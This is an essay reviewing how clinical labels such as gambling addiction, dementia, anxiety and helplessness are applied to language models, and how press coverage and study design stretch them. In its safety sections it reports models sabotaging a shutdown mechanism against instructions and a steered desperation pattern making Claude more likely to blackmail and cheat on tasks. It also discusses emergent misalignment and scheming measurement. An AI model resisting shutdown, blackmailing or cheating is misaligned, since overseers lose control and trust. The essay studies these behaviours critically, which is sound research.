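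The fall from 35% to 0.3% is also not evidence of predictive validity. Nobody can treat a patient by adjusting their brain toward 280 preferred replies, so there are no human results to compare it with. Reassurance has a human counterpart, but telling a model that it is naturally calm also instructs it how to write.

To transfer successfully, a clinical technique has to work better than what a developer would have done without clinical knowledge. Recovery from a spiral is a good test because preference training left that problem largely unsolved and therapists have much experience with people who are already distressed. A developer could take conversations in which Gemma has begun to spiral and insert a technique that helps such people. The comparisons should include a technique of similar length that does not help people, a plain instruction to start the puzzle again, and deleting Gemma's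 earlier replies. Deletion has no equivalent in therapy, and the earlier experiment suggests that it would be hard to beat. If the technique that helps people worked better than all three, clinical knowledge would have contributed something.

Research on helplessness found that an early experience of control protected dogs from becoming helpless later, which suggests a less obvious prediction about Gemma. A developer could train two copies of Gemma on solvable puzzles with the same number of rejections. For the first copy, the rejections would stop when it corrected its mistake, while the second would receive them at the same points whatever it did. Both copies would then face impossible puzzles in a new conversation. If only practice with rejection matters, they should do equally well. If control protects a model as it protected the dogs, the first copy should write calmer replies or keep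 trying for longer. Knowing only that Gemma writes frustrated replies would give a developer no particular reason to expect that difference.

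## When does a clinical label mislead evaluation, and when does it help?

A clinical label like "helpless" can suggest a useful experiment, but it can also lead people to assume that whatever else they know about the condition in humans, such as its causes and usual course, applies to the machine without testing any of it.

### From "addiction-like" to "real gambling addiction"

Lee and colleagues posted the first version of their slot-machine study in September 2025 and the NeurIPS version in November 2026. The title is still *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, but the claims are more modest.

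Ynetnews covered the first version in *Top AI models show signs of real gambling addiction, mimicking human behavior*. It reported that the researchers had found separate "decision-making circuits" for risk and caution, and that activating them could make a model stop gambling or keep playing. The researchers reportedly took this to suggest that AI may develop internal structures resembling human compulsion.

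In the 2026 version, Lee and colleagues define "addiction-like" as a description of behavior. They call their evidence from the models' internal activity correlational and say their interventions do not amount to control over a circuit. The features that predict risky bets turned out not to affect the bets. They also liken the behavior to two failures that AI researchers had already named, and neither name suggests a craving. Goal misgeneralization is when a system pursues a learned goal where it doesn't fit, and reward hacking is when a system earns a reward without doing the intended task.

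Press coverage mostly ignored these distinctions. Awesome Capital's *AI models can develop ‘humanlike’ gambling addiction when given more freedom* (2026) reported that AI systems can "spiral into gambling-style addiction". WDEF's *Study Finds Popular AI Bots Show Signs Of Gambling Addiction* quoted a model's remark that a win could help recover some of its losses, and described this as "demonstrating compulsive behavior patterns". But a win does recover some of a player's losses, so a player with no compulsion could accurately say the same. Ynetnews also listed "Claude 3.5" and "Haiku" as two leading models, but Claude 3.5 Haiku is a single, fairly small model.

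Journalists are only partly to blame. A title about whether models can develop an addiction encourages such headlines, and the 2026 wording appeared ten months after the Awesome Capital post.

The word "addiction" can also influence what researchers measure. Researchers who expect an addiction look for loss chasing, raised targets and talk of winning money back. Without that expectation, a researcher trying to explain why an agent stays in a losing game would first ask whether it knows the odds are against it. Lee and colleagues tested this too, and found that a sentence of advice nearly eliminated bankruptcies in two of the models. None of the three news items mentions ignorance of the odds as a possible explanation.

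### Chatbots that failed a dementia test

In December 2024, a medical journal published *Age against the machine*, in which Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz gave chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a screening test for dementia. Doctors generally consider a score of 26 out of 30 normal. ChatGPT-4o scored 26, ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each scored 25, Gemini 1.5 scored 22, and Gemini 1.0 scored 16, the lowest. The researchers concluded that almost all of the chatbots showed signs of mild cognitive impairment.

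The study was partly a joke. An editor's note in The Star's *When AI chatbots show signs of potential dementia* (2025) explains that the Christmas issue of the *BMJ* features quirky and light-hearted research. The researchers were questioning the assumption that AI would soon replace doctors and, as Landymore pointed out in *Aging AI Chatbots Show Signs of Cognitive Decline in Dementia Test*, did not aim to diagnose the chatbots. But the wording grew stronger as the story spread. The press release from BMJ Group (2024), the journal's publisher, announced "signs of cognitive decline" and repeated the researchers' suggestion that neurologists may soon be treating "new, virtual patients". In Scimex's *Almost all leading AI chatbots show signs of early dementia*, "cognitive decline" became "early dementia".

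A person with an impairment has usually lost an ability, or never developed one that most people have. Doctors who suspect dementia look for a loss. ChatGPT-4 had not lost any ability, because its weights were fixed. A single test could not have shown a loss anyway, since researchers would have had to give the same model the same test twice, some months apart.

The comparison with aging has the same fault. HealthDay (2024) quotes the researchers as writing that "older" chatbots, like older patients, tend to do worse. They added that the gap between the two Gemini models, released less than a year apart, "may indicate rapidly progressing dementia". But the later model scored six points higher than Gemini 1.0, and Gemini 1.0 did not get worse when the later model came out.

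The total score also did not show which tasks the chatbots had failed. They did worst on visual and empathy tests, and all of them failed tasks that required visual abstraction and executive function (planning and controlling one's actions). The researchers used text prompts to give the chatbots the Montreal test, which includes copying a cube and drawing a clock. A patient with early Alzheimer's disease often loses points for forgetting a short list of words, so a patient and a chatbot could both score 25 without failing any of the same tasks.

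A hospital considering these chatbots in 2024 needed to know about their visual failures. All five models are now long out of date, so their scores are not evidence about current chatbots.

### Four separate mistakes

Someone who applies a clinical label may assume that the cause of the disorder in people also caused the model's behavior. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers put ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok on the therapist's couch*, reported that the chatbots described their safety training as parental punishment and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, as betrayal. A reader who takes these descriptions as accounts of trauma will conclude that safety training injured the chatbots, and a developer who agrees might reduce it. But in a later experiment by Khadangi and colleagues, the chatbots' anxiety scores were close to zero with a neutral interviewer, even though their training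 was the same.

A clinical label can also lead people to borrow a prognosis or a remedy from the human disorder. The remark about rapidly progressing dementia borrows a prognosis, though only as a joke. Anyone who took it seriously would expect a chatbot to deteriorate and might plan to replace it before it did. A borrowed remedy can also waste effort. Reassurance helped Gemma somewhat, but training on pairs of calm and frustrated replies, which has no human counterpart, helped far more.

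A third mistake is *treating one score as a syndrome*. When a patient scores 25 on the Montreal test, a doctor investigates further, because poor sleep, little schooling or depression could also explain the result. The chatbots' scores were treated as diagnoses without that step. A more recent example comes from Fortune (2026). Richard Ren and his colleagues created images and other inputs that made models report being happier, which Fortune compared to digital "drugs", and at the extremes the models showed signs "that look like addiction". Ren explained that the procedure optimizes only for which of two things a model prefers. It therefore guarantees that the model will strongly prefer the resulting image, so this preference can't be evidence of addiction. More convincing evidence would be a model that repeatedly abandoned useful work for another look at the image, even when this meant losing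 something it otherwise pursued.

Evaluators who start from a list of human disorders may also *overlook failures that have no human name*. For example, a model's moral preferences can reverse when two options get new labels. No psychiatric manual describes this, so no clinical questionnaire would detect it, although it matters greatly to anyone relying on the model's judgment. In the soccer-betting experiment, an evaluator looking for compulsive gambling could record Kimi K2.5's accidental final bet as a symptom and never find the error.

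### Misalignment and its measurement

AI safety researchers have the same problem with words like "deception", "scheming" and "self-preservation". In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that many studies of such behavior need stronger evidence for their claims. They don't object to human terms as such. They propose levels of evidence that depend on whether a claim is about behavior, functional impact or the causal mechanism inside a model. The levels are meant to give authors, reviewers and readers a shared vocabulary for noticing when a study's conclusion goes further than its design allows. A checklist helps authors check their own work for this problem.

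In one set of experiments, models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even though their prompt told them to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that much of this behavior came from ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task. A record of the behavior is enough to report that a model disabled the mechanism. To attribute the behavior to self-preservation, researchers also have to remove the ambiguity and the unfinished task and check whether the model still disables the mechanism.

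Even a purely behavioral measurement can depend on choices that readers don't see. Gupta and colleagues studied replies from models with *emergent misalignment*, the broad misbehavior that can follow training on insecure code. Other language models had scored such replies, and a reply counted as misaligned if its score passed a threshold. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same replies with different judges and different rules for scores exactly on the threshold, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Two laboratories could therefore report rates of 4% and 12% for models that behave identically.

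This doesn't show that emergent misalignment is an artifact, because a large difference between a trained model and its original version would still be informative if the same judge scored both by the same rules. But comparing the trained model only with its original version may not be enough. Gupta and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but unusual material. Its coherent replies were counted as misaligned 5.88% of the time after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.52% of the time after training on toilet humor and similar themes. A researcher who finds a rate of 6% after training on insecure code therefore can't attribute all of it to the code being insecure, since some of it may come from training on unusual material of any kind.

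The data behind a label can also be weak. Gupta and colleagues found that many studies of emergent misalignment use about 50 test questions, and some use fewer than 10. They also found that 18% of the scenarios in DeceptionBench, a deception test whose makers reported 97.1% agreement with human judges, lacked the information needed to decide what was true. Researchers may also use one name for quite different tests. One benchmark for "situational awareness" consists of tasks on a Linux computer, while another consists mostly of questions. A model could do well on one and badly on the other, and both results would be described as measuring its situational awareness.

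Gupta and colleagues also mention a 2025 paper in which Summerfield and colleagues compared studies of scheming AI with the ape-language research of the 1970s. Summerfield and colleagues found the same tendency in both to attribute human traits too freely, rely on anecdotes and use mental terms without justification. The ape researchers had taught chimpanzees to sign and reported that the animals were forming sentences. Herbert Terrace, who ran one of these projects, later studied video recordings of his chimpanzee Nim and found that many of Nim's signs imitated what a teacher had just signed. The equivalent check for a language model is to read the context just before a striking reply. The parallel suggests that impressive examples, however many, can't replace a control, though it doesn't show that claims about scheming are wrong.

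### Does the wording affect readers?

Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analyzed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms are common in work on language models and becoming more so. They worry more about the assumptions behind the terms than about the terms themselves, which they concede are often useful. One of the five assumptions they examine is that researchers should evaluate language models with tests made for people. Giving a chatbot a dementia test or an anxiety questionnaire depends on this assumption. Ibrahim and Cheng argue that the alternatives are promising but little explored.

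There is little experimental evidence that human terms mislead the public, though many critics also assume they do. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Half of the texts used human terms. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society.

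The wording had little or no effect on their answers. Another 97 people read articles that warned of catastrophic risks from AI, and their views changed substantially, so the experiment could detect a change in opinion.

This is good evidence against the idea that a few human verbs quickly change what people think about AI policy. It is much weaker evidence about clinical labels, because the texts described models with the word "think", not "traumatized" or "addicted", and the survey had no question about whether AI can suffer. Unlike these texts, a headline about "real gambling addiction" makes a claim about what AI models are like. The warnings also made such a claim, and they did change people's minds. Hou and colleagues point out that small effects could add up when people encounter such language for years.

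### What labels are good for

Giving up clinical terms would make some discoveries less likely. Clinicians know that people with poor self-control often abandon limits they have set for themselves, so Lee and colleagues checked whether models raised their own targets. A researcher who counted only bankruptcies would have missed the raised targets. Schulz's experiments with twin copies also came from research on helplessness, and they revealed an effect of control on learning that few people would have looked for otherwise.

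Labels can also draw attention to a risk before anyone understands it. A bank about to let an AI agent trade will probably notice a report that such agents gamble compulsively, but is less likely to notice one that their ratio of bet to balance rises after a loss. Lee and colleagues recommend monitoring both the behavior and the internal states of agents with this kind of freedom, which is sensible whether or not the agents have anything like an addiction. But the attention helps only if someone then tests the agent the bank intends to use.

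Clinical labels also help because researchers have spent decades finding out how clinical measures go wrong. Gupta and colleagues cite a review of nine safety benchmarks in which four did not define what they were measuring and eight had no human results for comparison. Established clinical tests normally have both a definition and human results. Even though human norms may not apply to a machine, a good experimental design often does, such as Ahmed's experiment offering a choice between cocaine and sweet water.

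Refusing a label can also be a mistake. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined "anthropodenial" for the refusal to see human-like traits in animals that have them. His argument relied on common ancestry, so it gives no direct support to comparisons with language models. But part of it still applies, because evaluators who decide in advance that no machine can have anything like compulsion will not run the experiments that could prove them wrong.

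A more modest defense of the label "addicted" draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) explains his view that the best way to predict some systems is to treat them as if they had beliefs and desires. Someone might defend "addicted" in the same way, as a useful fiction. That is reasonable as long as the label helps predict something, such as what the model will do in a new game, better than a plain record of its earlier bets does.

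### Pleasure, pain and welfare

Mistakenly refusing to apply a clinical label would be most serious if it led people to ignore suffering. In the review *Do bots feel bad?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams asks whether language models have *functional valence*, meaning states that have the same causes and effects as pleasant or unpleasant feelings, whether or not the model experiences them. On a widely held view, any being that can consciously feel pleasure or pain has interests that people ought to consider. Williams argues that functional valence is necessary but not sufficient for such feelings, so evidence about it bears on a model's welfare even while nobody knows whether the model is conscious. He also gives a practical reason to investigate, which is that a system prone to something like panic should not be working in a hospital, even if it feels nothing.

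Two of the studies he reviews show how much the choice of words matters. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read stories about 171 emotions and extracted a pattern of internal activity for each emotion. The main dimension along which the patterns differed correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made Claude more likely to use blackmail and to cheat on tasks. But the researchers found no separate set of patterns for Claude's own emotions, because the same patterns also represented the feelings of users and fictional characters. They still find the term "functional emotions" useful.

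Ren and colleagues, who made the digital "drugs", showed models pairs of conversations and asked which "experience" had made them happier. Across 56 models, the choices were reasonably consistent, and more so in larger models. The researchers call the result "experienced utility". However, the models had not taken part in these conversations; the researchers had inserted transcripts into the context, with labels that made it look as if they had. A model could answer by judging which conversation had gone better, as a reader could. When the researchers asked for a happiness rating from 1 to 7, the ratings correlated with the choices at only 0.47 on average, although both were supposed to measure the same thing.

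Williams concludes that these experiments do not adequately distinguish valence from preferences, value judgments, role-play or the attribution of feelings to someone else, and that important aspects of valence remain untested. He does not conclude that models lack valence. "Valence" is a helpful label because philosophers and psychologists have described in some detail what pleasant and unpleasant states do, so researchers know what to test next. Calling the transcripts "experiences" is less helpful because it assumes part of what the experiment was meant to test.

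### Replacing a label with a description

Freire and colleagues recommend describing AI systems by the specific capacities they have demonstrated. For a disorder-like behavior, a useful description names the model, the situation, the measure and the comparison. The evidence that would justify the label can then be listed separately:

| Label | Measurable description | Evidence the label would still need |
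|---|---|---|
| Addicted to gambling | With bets of up to $70, LLaMA-3.1-8B went bankrupt in 85% of games when it could change its bet every round and in 5% when it had to keep its first bet | The same internal cause also affects other parts of the disorder, such as raising targets |
| Anxious | GPT-4's average score on a 20-item questionnaire rose from 31 to 68 when a trauma account came before each item | A change in other behavior that forecasters could not predict from the account |
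| Cognitively impaired | ChatGPT-4 scored 25 out of 30 on a test designed for people and failed tasks of visual abstraction | A fall in the same model's score over time |
| Self-preserving | A model disabled a shutdown mechanism although its prompt told it to allow the shutdown | The same behavior with clear instructions and no unfinished task |

These descriptions are longer and harder to remember than the labels, but a developer can act on them without first deciding whether LLaMA is addicted. For example, a developer could fix the size of LLaMA's bet at the start and test whether this also works in the agent's real task.
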